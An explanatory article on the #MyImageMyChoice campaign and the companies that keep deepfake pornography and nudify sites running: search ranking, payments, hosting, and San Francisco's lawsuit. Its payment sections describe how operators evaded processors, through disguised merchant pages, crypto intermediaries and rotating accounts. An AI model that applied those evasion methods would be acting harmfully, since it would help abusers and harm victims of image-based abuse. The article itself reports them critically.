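# MyImageMyChoice and the pressure on companies that keep deepfake pornography websites running

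## What did #MyImageMyChoice ask companies to do about deepfake websites?

A deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do something they did not do. A 2023 Security Hero study, cited in Rodgers's *The rise of AI 'porn'*, reported that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those depicted women. Deepfake pornography is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a person, real or fake, that are made or shared without that person's consent. Campaigners often call NCII image-based sexual abuse or intimate image abuse. According to Rodgers, specialist websites host about 90 per cent of deepfake pornography, and those websites depend on services from ordinary businesses.

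#MyImageMyChoice is a coalition of survivors and advocates that has tried to get those services withdrawn. Its chief target was MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025.

### From law reform to the companies

The British filmmaker Sophie Compton came across deepfake forums on the anonymous message board 4chan in 2020, according to *We Need A Digital #MeToo* (Kent, 2024). The campaign that followed, #MyImageMyChoice, started with the law rather than with technology companies. On an early web page, it said it would focus first on legislation in England and Wales, then on American law in early 2021. Survivors' testimony that it gathered went into a review by the Law Commission, the body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. Several members of Parliament, including Jess Phillips and Maria Miller, backed the campaign.

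Compton and her co-founder Reuben Hamlyn also directed the documentary *Another Body* (2023). It follows an American student, "Taylor", who finds deepfake pornography of herself online and works out that a former flatmate made it. She goes to the police and learns that making such videos is legal in her state. Officers eventually call the man, who neither admits nor denies it, and the case goes no further. The film disguises Taylor with a deepfake, which viewers learn only after ten minutes. Compton told Rodgers that she saw "a problem of the internet architecture" and of missing regulation, and that she did not object to the technology itself.

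That diagnosis shifts the focus from individual offenders to whoever keeps the websites running. By January 2024 the women's rights organisation Equality Now (2024) was describing the campaign as urging governments and regulators to block the sites. In March survivors, officials and representatives of leading technology companies met at an online summit on deepfake abuse. The same month the New York Times columnist Kristof (2024), in *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views*, quoted Compton on what had become "a kind of crazy industry" and directed most of his criticism at Google.

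### MrDeepFakes before it closed

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, after Reddit banned the forum where people had been sharing deepfakes. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of the site, based on public data collected from it in October and November 2023. Visitors landed on a video library, which then held 42,986 sexual deepfakes from 1,880 uploaders. The site also had a forum with about 611,000 public profiles, and more than half of the forum's threads were about how to make the videos.

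The forum was also a market. Buyers posted requests for custom videos, sellers replied, and they usually moved to private messages to haggle. Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests. Only 58 posts included usable prices, which averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. The site's rules allowed only celebrities as subjects, but of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 271 fell far short of the site's minimum follower counts. The researchers could find no online presence for 29 of those 271.

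How many people used the site is harder to establish, because the published figures are given in different units. The campaign's petition gives "over 14 million hits a month". Turner, in *Notorious Deepfake Porn Site Mr. Deepfakes Shuts Down for Good*, gives a reported 13 million monthly visitors at the site's peak. Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, gave Rodgers a figure of 13.4 million hits a month for the largest of the websites that create such images, but did not name it. "Hits" loosely means visits, so a person or device that returns every day accounts for about thirty hits a month but, strictly speaking, only one visitor. Fourteen million hits could therefore come from far fewer than 13 million visitors. Neither the petition nor Turner explains how the number was calculated, and the three figures are so close that they may all be estimates of visits, with "visitors" used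 by mistake.

Han and colleagues instead counted how many times people had played the videos, which was more than 1.5 billion by November 2023. That averages somewhat more than 20 million plays a month over the site's life to that point. One visit can include several plays, so 13 or 14 million visits a month is at least plausible.

The petition calls MrDeepFakes the world's biggest deepfake pornography site. It was probably the most prominent, and the deepfake expert Henry Ajder called it the "central node" of the abuse in CBS News's *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support*, but it did not have the most posts. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied two other sites, which they leave unnamed to avoid sending visitors there. The deepfake section of one held 104,418 posts from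 12,151 contributors, compared with 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors on MrDeepFakes. The other had even more posts, but its total covers general "celebrity" and "AI-generated" categories, so it probably includes some material that is not deepfake pornography of real people.

### What such a site needs from other businesses

An infrastructure company provides a service that a website needs to be found, get paid or stay online. Campaigners look among these companies for a chokepoint, a service whose loss would stop or shrink the site because the site cannot easily replace it.

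A site needs a domain name, the address that people type or click. The operator rents it from a registrar, which keeps the records that direct visitors to the site's server. A court can order a domain seizure, which transfers the address to the authorities and stops visitors from reaching the site there. Bradbury (2026), in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, reported the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites, which disrupted access to videos of about 1,200 people. But a new name costs little. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traces one network of nudify tools (websites or apps that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image) across many similar domains, some of which dated from around the same time. An operator who loses a domain name mostly loses the links and search ranking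 it had built up.

The videos are stored on a hosting company's servers. Many companies rent out server space, and some, which security researchers call "bulletproof" hosts, tolerate abusive customers. But moving 43,000 videos to a new host takes more work than registering a domain name, and the operator can do it only if they have kept a copy.

A protective layer usually sits between a website's host and its visitors. According to ADL, the American anti-hate organisation, the internet company Cloudflare supplies this layer through a content delivery network, which sends each visitor to a nearby server that holds a stored copy of the page, and a security shield, which absorbs attacks that would otherwise knock the site offline. A site with many enemies can hardly operate without such a shield. The news outlet Indicator examined 85 websites that sell nudify services and found signs in their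 source code that Amazon and Cloudflare supply hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. This does not prove that the 62 sites would be unable to find other providers.

Organic search, meaning unpaid search results, appears to be the main way people reach deepfake websites. The most widely repeated figure comes from the campaign's own 2024 analysis of deepfake abuse. Ali (2025), in *Deconstructing deepfake abuse*, cites #MyImageMyChoice for the finding that Google drives 68 per cent of traffic to the top 40 websites dedicated to such abuse. The American advocacy group UltraViolet repeats the figure less precisely in *RECLAIM THE DOMAIN*, writing of "at least 68%" and of such websites in general, without mentioning the top 40. A separate Channel 4 News investigation similarly found that more than 70 per cent of visitors reached deepfake websites through search engines, according to Roscommon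 Herald's *'Haunting' to see deepfake pornography of myself, says journalist Cathy Newman*.

A site would probably lose less than these shares suggest if Google dropped it, because some of those visitors already know the site's name and use Google only to get there. Social media can also send visitors. Ali cites a finding by the analytics company Graphika that the number of links to deepfake websites posted on platforms such as Reddit and X rose by 2,000 per cent in 2023. Still, no other single service on this list brings in new visitors on Google's scale, and an operator cannot buy an equivalent elsewhere, so search is the strongest candidate for a chokepoint.

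Lost income is easier for these websites to replace. Kristof names advertising and premium subscriptions as their usual sources of income. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, reviewing earlier research on problematic websites, report that operators who lose mainstream advertisers turn to fringe advertising networks, and those who lose card payments turn to cryptocurrency. MrDeepFakes had already turned to cryptocurrency. Its users paid for downloads and technical help with tokens, which Han and colleagues found were sold only through a cryptocurrency payment processor, for a minimum of $1.99 in Bitcoin. Mainstream payment companies still had some influence over the people who made the videos. About 35 per cent of video descriptions linked to outside services, and roughly half of those links led to payment or subscription pages, including on PayPal and Patreon.

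### The #BlockMrDeepfakes petition

My Image My Choice put its demands to the companies in a Change.org petition, *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*. It opens with the words of survivors and describes two sites, MrDeepFakes and a board where users trade intimate images of former partners and classmates, sorted by town, college or school. The 9500+ in the title therefore counts websites for real images as well as deepfake sites. The petition does not include a list of the sites or the method used to count them.

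The organisers of #MyImageMyChoice say that search engines like Google, internet service providers like Verizon and credit card companies like Visa "could block these sites". Their central demand is that governments and corporations do so immediately. They do not explain what blocking would involve, which would differ for each company.

The request to Google most naturally means removing pages from search results, which would leave them online. A milder option is down-ranking, which moves a page or site lower in the results, and Google's changes later in 2024 were of this kind. Verizon could refuse to connect its own subscribers to a site, but this wouldn't affect anyone else's. (Geo-blocking, in which a site refuses visitors from a particular country, is normally the site operator's decision.) Visa could stop its cards from being used to pay the sites. That would have done little directly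 against MrDeepFakes, with its Bitcoin tokens, but it might have hurt other sites on the campaign's list that took cards.

Neither the petition nor the campaign's early web page names a hosting company, registrar or protection service. Other groups did target such companies. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, put Cloudflare on its 2024 "Dirty Dozen" list partly because it served sites that host deepfake tools, according to The Christian Post's *Apple, Roblox, LinkedIn*. The campaign's omission matters for judging its influence because MrDeepFakes blamed its closure on the loss of an unnamed "critical service provider", in a notice reproduced in WUSF's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

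A copy of the petition page saved in May 2026 shows 58,023 signatures but no launch date. Years earlier, while the campaign was still concentrating on law reform, it had already reported nearly 50,000 signatures on a Change.org petition. If the organisers later rewrote that petition under a new title, most people signed it before it demanded that Google, Verizon and Visa block websites.

### The argument from existing policies

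My Image My Choice writes that these companies "already have policies about harmful content" and asks why those policies don't cover this abuse. This is an appeal to consistency, because a company that already restricts some harmful material cannot claim to be neutral when survivors ask it to restrict more.

Kristof pointed out that someone who asks Google how to kill themselves sees a suicide helpline first, and that a question about poisoning a spouse gets little practical help. He also tested one set of search terms. Seven of Google's top ten video results were explicit sex videos involving female celebrities, compared with all ten on Microsoft's Bing and none on Yahoo. A single search by a columnist is thin evidence about search engines in general, but it shows that a search engine could return something else. His suicide example supports a more modest remedy than the petition's, because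 putting a helpline at the top changes what people see first but does not remove whole websites from the results.

Google and Microsoft told Kristof that victims could already apply to have links to such images removed from search results, and Google added that it was developing further safeguards. But victims have to request the removal of each link themselves. Breeze Liu, a survivor whom Kristof interviewed, had found material of herself at 832 or more links. The practical case for the campaign's approach is that blocking a dedicated site would deal with all of its pages at once.

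Some other opponents of these sites wanted less. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft Owen's bill on sexually explicit deepfakes, told Rodgers that she did not expect a clearer law to lead to the de-listing of every such site, but would welcome much more active down-ranking. UltraViolet asks for more than the petition does. It wants Google to remove all websites dedicated to this abuse from its results, including those that create the images, and to use the top three results for information about the harm and help for survivors.

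Network companies have a stronger objection than search engines, because they are further from the content and mostly do not rank pages. Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022 after an online campaign by one of its targets, the streamer Clara Sorrenti. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, cited an immediate threat to human life but still called the decision "a dangerous one that we are not comfortable with", Fortune (2022) reported. The case gave campaigners a precedent, but one with a high threshold. The petition describes the effects of image abuse as potentially life-threatening, and Andrea Powell, who works with deepfake victims, told Kristof that most survivors she speaks to have contemplated suicide. But Prince was responding to specific, targeted threats, and a company that kept to that threshold could treat the slower harm of a deepfake library differently.

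## Did Google's 2024 ranking changes reduce traffic to deepfake sites?

Google's changes probably reduced traffic, at least for a while. In early May 2024, around the time Google began down-ranking the two most popular deepfake pornography websites, their search traffic was over a fifth below its recent average. But those figures cover only ten days, and Google announced its most far-reaching measures later, on 31 July. Nudify tools mostly escaped the new penalty, and researchers still found them high in search results in 2025.

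### How much the sites relied on search

Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Google search was the main source of traffic to deepfake pornography websites. Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024) puts Google's share of that traffic at almost half in mid-2023. #MyImageMyChoice published a higher figure in 2024, 68 per cent for the top 40 sites, but the two estimates may cover different sites and dates. Indicator reports that 60 per cent of traffic to MrDeepFakes in June 2024 came from organic search, which includes search engines other than Google.

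Some of those visitors were not looking for a particular website, and ranking matters most for people like them. NBC News found in January 2024 that Google and Bing put deepfake pornography of female celebrities at the top of some image searches, alongside tools advertised for making it, according to PetaPixel's *Google and Bing Put AI Deepfake Porn at Top* (2024).

### The fall in May 2024

In May 2024 a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was lowering deepfake pornography in its search rankings. The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* reported that the websites still appeared in the results and that some victims' advocates called the change too little too late.

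Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's check of the effect, which used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. In the first ten days of May, desktop search traffic to MrDeepFakes was 21 per cent below its average for the previous six months. Traffic to the second most popular site was down 25 per cent. These figures exclude phones and combine all search engines. Bloomberg cites estimates that Google handles 80 to 90 per cent of all searches. If Google had the same share of searches leading to MrDeepFakes, and other engines sent as many people as before, the site lost between 23 and 26 per cent of its desktop visits from Google.

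The site's total audience would have shrunk by less than 21 per cent. Suppose the 21 per cent fall applied to every device and country, while visits by other routes held steady. If search supplied 60 per cent of visits in June, after the fall, it must have supplied about 66 per cent before. The site would then have lost about 14 per cent of all its visits, a noticeable loss but far too small to close it.

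Also in April, two of the biggest deepfake websites, probably the same two, began geo-blocking visitors from the United Kingdom. *The Biggest Deepfake Porn Website Is Now Blocked in the UK*, a WIRED report reposted by l33tdawg (2024), says this happened days after the British government announced plans to make creating such images a crime. The blocking might have contributed to the fall, but not directly, because Bloomberg describes the traffic that fell as US-based.

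Even if the percentages included other countries, the block could hardly explain all of the fall. The UK has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so if the sites had only American and British visitors, who used them at equal rates, losing every British visitor would have cut traffic by about 17 per cent. Visitors from other countries would make that percentage smaller.

The choice of baseline is a better reason for caution. The previous six months included January 2024, when deepfakes of Taylor Swift went viral and X temporarily shut down some searches (Williams, 2024, *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously*). If the publicity also sent unusually many people to deepfake websites, traffic in May would have looked low by comparison even if Google had changed nothing.

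However, search visibility data also suggests that Google's changes had an effect. The marketing company Semrush estimates a website's visibility in Google's results from where its pages rank, not how many people visit them. MrDeepFakes lost 11 per cent of its visibility between April and May. By 1 August the drop looked more like 40 per cent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024). A British geo-block or a fading news story would not obviously cause that. The 40 per cent figure was read from a chart the day after Google's July announcement, so most of the decline must have come from changes Google had already made.

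### What Google announced in July

*How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* (Higham, 2024) set out Google's new measures on 31 July. People could already ask Google to remove fake explicit images of themselves from search, and Google now promised to do more with each successful request.

When Google agrees to remove a fake sexual image that a woman has found under her own name, it also tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about her, such as her name and employer. It then scans for copies of the image and removes any it finds. This would have spared Breeze Liu much of the repetition in dealing with her 832 links. But the process begins only when a victim finds and reports an image, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) has pointed out that Google's duplicate matching may miss altered copies.

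Google also changed the results it shows when nobody has complained. If someone searches for explicit deepfakes of a named person, it now tries to put non-explicit pages, such as news articles about deepfakes, first. Higham wrote that the year's updates had reduced "exposure to explicit image results" on these searches by over 70 per cent.

Google's 70 per cent figure is much bigger than Bloomberg's 21 per cent, but it measures exposure to the pictures that Google displays for one kind of search, and Google did not publish the baseline or method behind it. That kind of search does not include searches for MrDeepFakes by name or for deepfakes in general. Google could therefore have cut exposure by 70 per cent while the websites lost far less of their traffic.

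The measure also depends on Google having better pages to show. Google promises high-quality pages "when it's available", which is harder for a woman no newspaper has written about than for a film star. When Williams ran some searches in August 2024, the changes seemed to work for Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, but deepfake videos of less famous influencers still appeared within the first three pages of results. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder was more positive. According to beSpacific's *Google is finally taking action to curb non-consensual deepfakes*, he told MIT Technology Review that the changes removed a huge amount of visibility.

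### How removed pages count against a whole site

The July measure most relevant to the campaign's demands was a penalty for entire websites. If Google has removed many of a site's pages for fake explicit imagery, it treats the removals as a sign of low quality and ranks the site's other pages lower.

By early 2024 Google had received over 13,000 copyright complaints about deepfake pornography, covering nearly 30,000 web addresses, and about 82 per cent of the complaints had led to removals, according to a WIRED analysis cited in Candid.Technology's *Deepfake content surge sparks urgent action from Google*. The largest site accounted for about 12,000 removal requests, and Google removed about 88 per cent of the material, or about 10,600 pages if each request concerned one page.

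Suppose this site was MrDeepFakes, which had almost 43,000 videos in late 2023. Even if every removed page showed a different video, the 10,600 removals covered only about a quarter of the library. The other 32,000 or so videos could still appear in search, and uploaders were adding more. Under a site-wide penalty, Google can use the removals as a reason to lower the remaining pages, including those about women who never filed a complaint or don't know the videos exist. But the penalty doesn't remove those pages from the results, so a person who adds the site's name to the search may still find them.

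WIRED counted copyright complaints, but the penalty Google announced in July is based on removals of fake explicit imagery. Google treats copyright removals as a separate reason to demote a site in its guide to ranking systems. Copyright belongs to whoever made the original video or photograph, so a streamer can often complain about stolen footage, while a woman whose colleague took the picture usually can't. A victim can request the removal of fake explicit imagery without owning the copyright.

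Before July 2024, Google's guide already said that it might demote sites after many removals of non-consensual explicit imagery. Google had explained in December 2023 how it handles websites with a high proportion of such imagery, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How It Handles Non-Consensual Explicit Imagery In Spam Policies* (2023). The revised guide added explicit fake content by name. It is hard to tell how much changed in practice, because the old rule could have covered deepfakes and the new one still says only that Google "may" apply the demotion.

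In June 2025 Google replaced "high volume" with "significant volume" in the guide. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Removal-Based Demotion Systems Changes Threshold* (2025) reported an explanation from Google's search specialist John Mueller that the absolute number of removals was not what mattered. If Google judges significance relative to a site's size, a small deepfake site could qualify after a few hundred removals, while a huge general platform might not after thousands.

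### Did the campaign persuade Google?

Bloomberg Law wrote that the May change came "after months of lobbying by victims and advocates". In July Higham credited "feedback from experts and victim-survivors". Both descriptions could include #MyImageMyChoice, but neither mentions it by name, and Google's announcement names no outside organisation. Williams names the campaign in her account of that summer's changes, but in connection with Microsoft, which the campaign had criticised over the Taylor Swift images.

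The campaign was pressing Google around the time its rankings changed. Its founders publicly blamed search engines for most of the traffic to deepfake websites, Candid.Technology reported, and technology companies attended the online summit on deepfake abuse in March 2024. Google's down-ranking became visible within about two months. Kristof's column, WIRED's analysis and the British government's announcement also came during those months, and NBC News had published its investigation in January. Any of these, alone or together, could have prompted Google's change.

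Another group, NCOSE, has a better-documented relationship with Google. NCOSE says it had been asking Google since 2021 to remove specific deepfake websites from search altogether. In 2023, when Google began blurring explicit images in its results and simplified its reporting process, it thanked NCOSE by name in a statement that the group published. Google is evidently willing to name an organisation that has influenced it, so the absence of names in July 2024 is a little more significant, though companies have many reasons to leave out such credits.

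Google also did less than these groups wanted. #MyImageMyChoice's petition had asked Google to block the websites, but Google down-ranked them instead, which is closer to what Clare McGlynn had said she would welcome. According to Williams, former employees told WIRED in July 2024 that senior staff had repeatedly refused to use StopNCII, a system that platforms such as Reddit and TikTok use to recognise intimate images that victims have already reported. Outside pressure therefore probably helped persuade Google to act, but Google decided which measures to take.

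### Why nudify tools escape the penalty

Indicator welcomed the July announcement but raised the main objection to it, which is that nudify tools can avoid the penalty. A site such as MrDeepFakes accumulates removals because it displays the abuse. A nudify tool usually doesn't host the images its users make, so victims have few pages to report and Google has too few removals to justify the penalty. These tools were receiving millions of visits from search at the time.

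Google was also still running adverts for deepfake pornography generators, despite promising to ban them. In one week, Indicator ran nine searches related to AI undressing and was shown 15 different adverts, which led to ten apps or websites. Indicator attributed the adverts to mistakes by Google's staff or software, not to a deliberate policy.

Higham wrote that it is technically difficult for search engines to tell explicit fakes from real, consensual material, such as an actor's nude scenes. This is Google's best defence of a cautious approach, and a fair reason not to suppress every explicit result for an actor's name. It is a much weaker reason to leave nudify tools in place, because Google can identify a website that offers to undress any woman in a photograph from the site's text, without judging whether an image is genuine. General image generators that offer undressing as one feature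 among many are harder to classify. Indicator found several of these among the advertisers and could not always tell how much of their business was abusive.

### Search results in 2025 and 2026

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a counter-extremism organisation, tested how easily people could find nudify tools. In *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) used a new Chrome account in the UK to search Google, Bing and Yahoo for three common terms for such tools. The first 20 results of every search included at least one link to a tool or to a forum that linked to one. Bing put a tool first for all three terms. Google and Yahoo did somewhat better, but each put a tool first at least once. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* confirmed that these were organic results, not adverts.

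Puglielli and Craanen used only three search terms from one country and did not repeat an earlier test, so their results cannot show whether Google had improved since 2024. But nudify tools were evidently still easy to find in 2025. The 31 tools in the study received almost 21 million visits in May 2025, though only some of those visitors will have come from search engines. In October 2025, ten leading nudify websites drew a combined total of more than 10 million visits, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. One of the best known had more than doubled its monthly traffic since the first half of the year.

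UltraViolet's Safer Search on Google campaign wants Google to remove all websites of both kinds from search, investigate face-swapping apps in its app store, and ban those that advertise sexual deepfakes elsewhere. A group of State Attorneys General (2025) added to the pressure in August 2025 by writing to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about deepfake NCII.

UltraViolet still quotes the 68 per cent figure in the present tense and gives no source for it. If it comes from #MyImageMyChoice's 2024 analysis, as seems likely, it describes the market before Google's changes could have had their full effect and before MrDeepFakes closed. It is good evidence of why campaigners targeted Google, but it can't show whether Google's measures have since failed.

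Google's main change in 2026 again concerned individual requests. In February, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) announced that people could report an image from a menu beside it in the results, include several images in one form and track their requests. They could also opt in to filtering of similar searches. This should be much easier than the earlier process, which NCOSE had criticised for requiring victims to supply web addresses and take screenshots of their own abuse. If more victims file successful requests as a result, more sites could reach the threshold for demotion. But the announcement did not mention nudify tools, and an easier form would lead to few removals of their pages.

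Deepfake sites also remained easy to find on Google by name. Between February and March 2026, researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College identified 38 sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes and found 34 of them in the first two pages of Google's results, including 20 on the first page. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) notes that the researchers searched for words from the sites' names, or even full addresses, so the result does not show what someone searching for a victim would see. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) also found that 47 records from a seized domain still came up on Google more than a month after the seizure. Down-ranking can keep a deepfake away from someone who searches for an actor with no particular website in mind. To stop people who already know a site's name from finding it through Google, the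 company would have to remove the site from search, as campaigners have asked.

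## How have payment and hosting companies responded?

Payment companies have mostly closed individual accounts, usually after a journalist pointed them out, while the companies that host or protect the sites have mostly kept serving them. The clearest results came from a lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney. By June 2025, after the suit was filed, ten leading nudify websites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Most of the evidence concerns nudify tools, which depend more on payments than a free video library does because they sell images directly.

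### How money reaches the sites

When someone pays a website by card, the site's payment processor, such as Stripe, sends the request through a card network, such as Visa, to the buyer's bank. The processor, or a bank it works with, has the contract with the website and should check what the site sells. Visa sets rules for its network but usually has no contract with the site. #MyImageMyChoice's petition named Visa, but a processor is normally better placed to notice a nudify tool and close its account.

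The check fails if the seller lies about its business. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) reports that a Californian company whose service could create deepfake pornography sent customers through a website posing as a remote hiring network to a Stripe account in the name of the company's founder. Stripe bans payments for adult material, but these payments appeared to come from a recruitment business.

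In July 2025, Indicator found that some of the 85 sites it studied took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram. In some cases, an intermediary called Luxury Fintech stood between the site and the payment processor.

In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 popular nudify sites and found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. A customer might see a Visa checkout while the operator received cryptocurrency, and the customer's bank might see only a cryptocurrency purchase. Operators who lose ordinary card processing may therefore still keep customers who want to pay by card.

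At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy in the Telegram app through Apple's or Google's app store. Apple and Google prohibit apps that make non-consensual nude images, but their payment systems can still process purchases of Stars that people later spend on such images.

Video libraries sell advertising space, whereas nudify tools buy it. Indicator found that Meta ran at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and December 2025. Meta therefore earned money from these businesses even though it had publicly committed to acting against such adverts.

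Nudify services also pay affiliates a commission for sending them customers. ISD found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites in its wider survey. One site's operators claimed to have paid out more than $2.6 million, with affiliates receiving up to 40 per cent of the revenue they brought in. If that is true, affiliates generated at least $6.5 million in sales for the site, but the operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate because they are trying to recruit more affiliates.

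### The Clothoff network

Bellingcat's February 2024 investigation followed the payments of Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify tools, and three similar services. All four had nearly identical payment pages built on the same template, and three used the same image and title. Three also named the same company, registered in a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. Some of the services' web addresses redirected visitors to one another, and Bellingcat found 35 related domains on one dedicated server.

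This is strong evidence that the services were connected, but weaker evidence of who owned them, since anyone can put another company's name on a web page. Clothoff's main site listed an Estonian company, whose owner told Bellingcat in February 2025 that the site was using the name without permission and that the company had never taken money from the site's users.

Clothoff employed salespeople, whom it called "dealers", to send customers to payment accounts it did not advertise publicly. Some sales looked like purchases of video game content. Another payment page was disguised as a computer repair shop, on a site that used Shopify's software and took payments through PayPal.

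Several companies acted after Bellingcat contacted them or published its findings:

- Patreon suspended an account that had been collecting subscriptions for one of the services.
- G2A, a gaming marketplace, suspended the sellers involved and said it was reporting them to the authorities.
- Skinsback, another gaming site, closed Clothoff's account.
- A PayPal account, a Stripe account and the Shopify site all stopped operating.

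Most mainstream payment companies already banned sales of this kind, but companies had not detected sellers who were breaking the rules. This was a larger problem in the payment industry than the gap the petition asks about, where companies' existing policies don't cover image abuse.

The network still had other ways to take payments after companies closed its accounts. Bellingcat saw more than a dozen payment options for Clothoff and one of its sister services, many of which the operators had rotated in and out over the preceding weeks and months. Clothoff's main domain still received 1.98 million visits in October 2025. The closures did not put Clothoff out of business, though they may have reduced its sales, which visits do not measure.

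### The attorneys general's letters

On 26 August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General announced that 47 attorneys general from US states and territories had written to technology and payment companies about deepfake NCII. The payment companies and services included Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay. The attorneys general asked them to explain how they find sellers of this material and stop them from taking payments. They also asked them to commit to enforcing their existing terms by looking for offenders before a journalist or victim reports them.

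The attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to describe how they restrict deepfake NCII and the tools that make it, and to restrict them further. They suggested showing warnings and directing people away from this material, as search engines already do when people search for suicide or how to make bombs. Kristof made a similar comparison in his 2024 column. The announcement does not mention #MyImageMyChoice, although the requests to search and card companies overlap with the campaign's.

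Attorneys general can investigate and sue, so a company has more reason to answer them than to answer a petition. But these letters asked for information and commitments, and the announcement set out no penalty for refusing. It is unclear whether any of the payment companies replied or changed its policy as a result. In February 2026, six months after the letters, Google made it easier to report explicit images, but that change did not concern payments.

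It is unclear from later surveys whether the letters had an effect. In March 2026 ISD found the names, logos or code of mainstream payment companies on many nudify sites, but it did not check whether the sites could take payments through them. Of its 27 detections of Stripe, 25 were mentions in a site's content and two came from Stripe's code. Square had the highest count, at 39 sites, but "square" is an ordinary word that an image editor might use. Some sites may display card logos mainly to reassure customers. ISD also had no comparable count from before the letters.

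### The companies that recur

ISD's technical evidence about the companies that keep nudify sites online is more reliable. ISD compiled a list of 181 sites from search engines and social media, then examined their domain records and other public technical data. Together, the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Similarweb estimates.

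| Service | Company | Sites, out of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 104 |
| Content delivery and hosting | Vercel | 28 |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 65 |
| Managing analytics and advertising code | Google | 93 |

ISD concluded that about three-quarters of the sites depended on Cloudflare or Vercel. If both companies refused to serve nudify tools, most of these sites would have to find a replacement at the same time. More than half of the sites use Google's tag manager, but a site can operate without it.

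The concentration does not prove that losing Cloudflare or Vercel would stop the sites from operating. Both companies are popular with ordinary businesses, and the sites may use them because they are cheap and convenient. ISD warned that operators could move quickly to other providers, and that lasting disruption would probably require several companies to act together. A nudify tool should also be easier to move than MrDeepFakes was, because it has no video library to transfer.

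ISD wrote that there was no suggestion that these providers knew nudify tools were using their services. They may not have known about many individual sites, but that is a weak defence for Cloudflare. Indicator had publicly named Cloudflare and Amazon in July 2025, so Cloudflare had at least had the opportunity to look for more such tools by December, when Indicator reported that five of the ten leading tools it tracked were still using Cloudflare.

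There are also fewer operators than websites. ISD found at least 12 clusters of domains with matching site icons among the 28 sites it examined closely, and some had the same contact email addresses or terms of service. Another ten domains shared an internet address at Vercel, which is weaker evidence of a common operator because a hosting company can put unrelated customers on one address. Operators seem to use several sites partly to reach different audiences and partly to stay in business if they lose a domain.

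Company registrations make the operators harder to pursue. ISD identified 14 companies behind sites in its sample and found none that was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had registrations in England and Belize, and its terms specified Estonian law. It used separate companies to collect customers' money and provide the service. A payment processor that checked only the company collecting the money might find a legitimate-looking British business.

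ISD named Cloudflare, Namecheap and Google as companies whose policies could disrupt a large share of the market. It also wanted the British government to bring app stores fully within the Online Safety Act, and regulators to clarify the responsibilities of hosting and financial companies. The Act already allows measures against businesses that serve an offending site, but ISD was unsure whether these could apply to cryptocurrency providers. It suggested its findings could help the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, as it develops rules for cryptocurrency.

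Payment and hosting restrictions would not stop people who make deepfakes on their own computers with free software, because they do not need a nudify website or its payment page. But the restrictions could make the abuse less convenient for people without the skill or patience to set up that software.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudify websites, as his office announced in *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). He alleged that they broke laws on deepfake pornography, the sharing of intimate images, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition. The defendants include Sol Ecom and Itai Tech, which Bellingcat had found listed on sites in the Clothoff network.

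In March 2025 Chiu's office added owners it had not previously identified. It has not explained in its announcements how it traced them. Public records often do not identify a site's owner, since ISD found that privacy services hid the registration details of 80 per cent of the domains it surveyed. Companies that bill the operator can help investigators because they may have a name or payment record that the public cannot see.

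By 2 June 2025, ten leading nudify sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Chiu credited the lawsuit and investigation, and said that some registrars and registries (the organisations that manage all the domains with a particular ending) had cooperated in taking sites down. This is better evidence of cooperation by infrastructure companies than the petition provides, but Chiu did not name the companies or say how many of the ten closures they helped with.

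One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent ban on operating nudify websites. The lawsuit alleged that Briver had run two of them. The ban may matter more than the money because it also covers any new site Briver might open.

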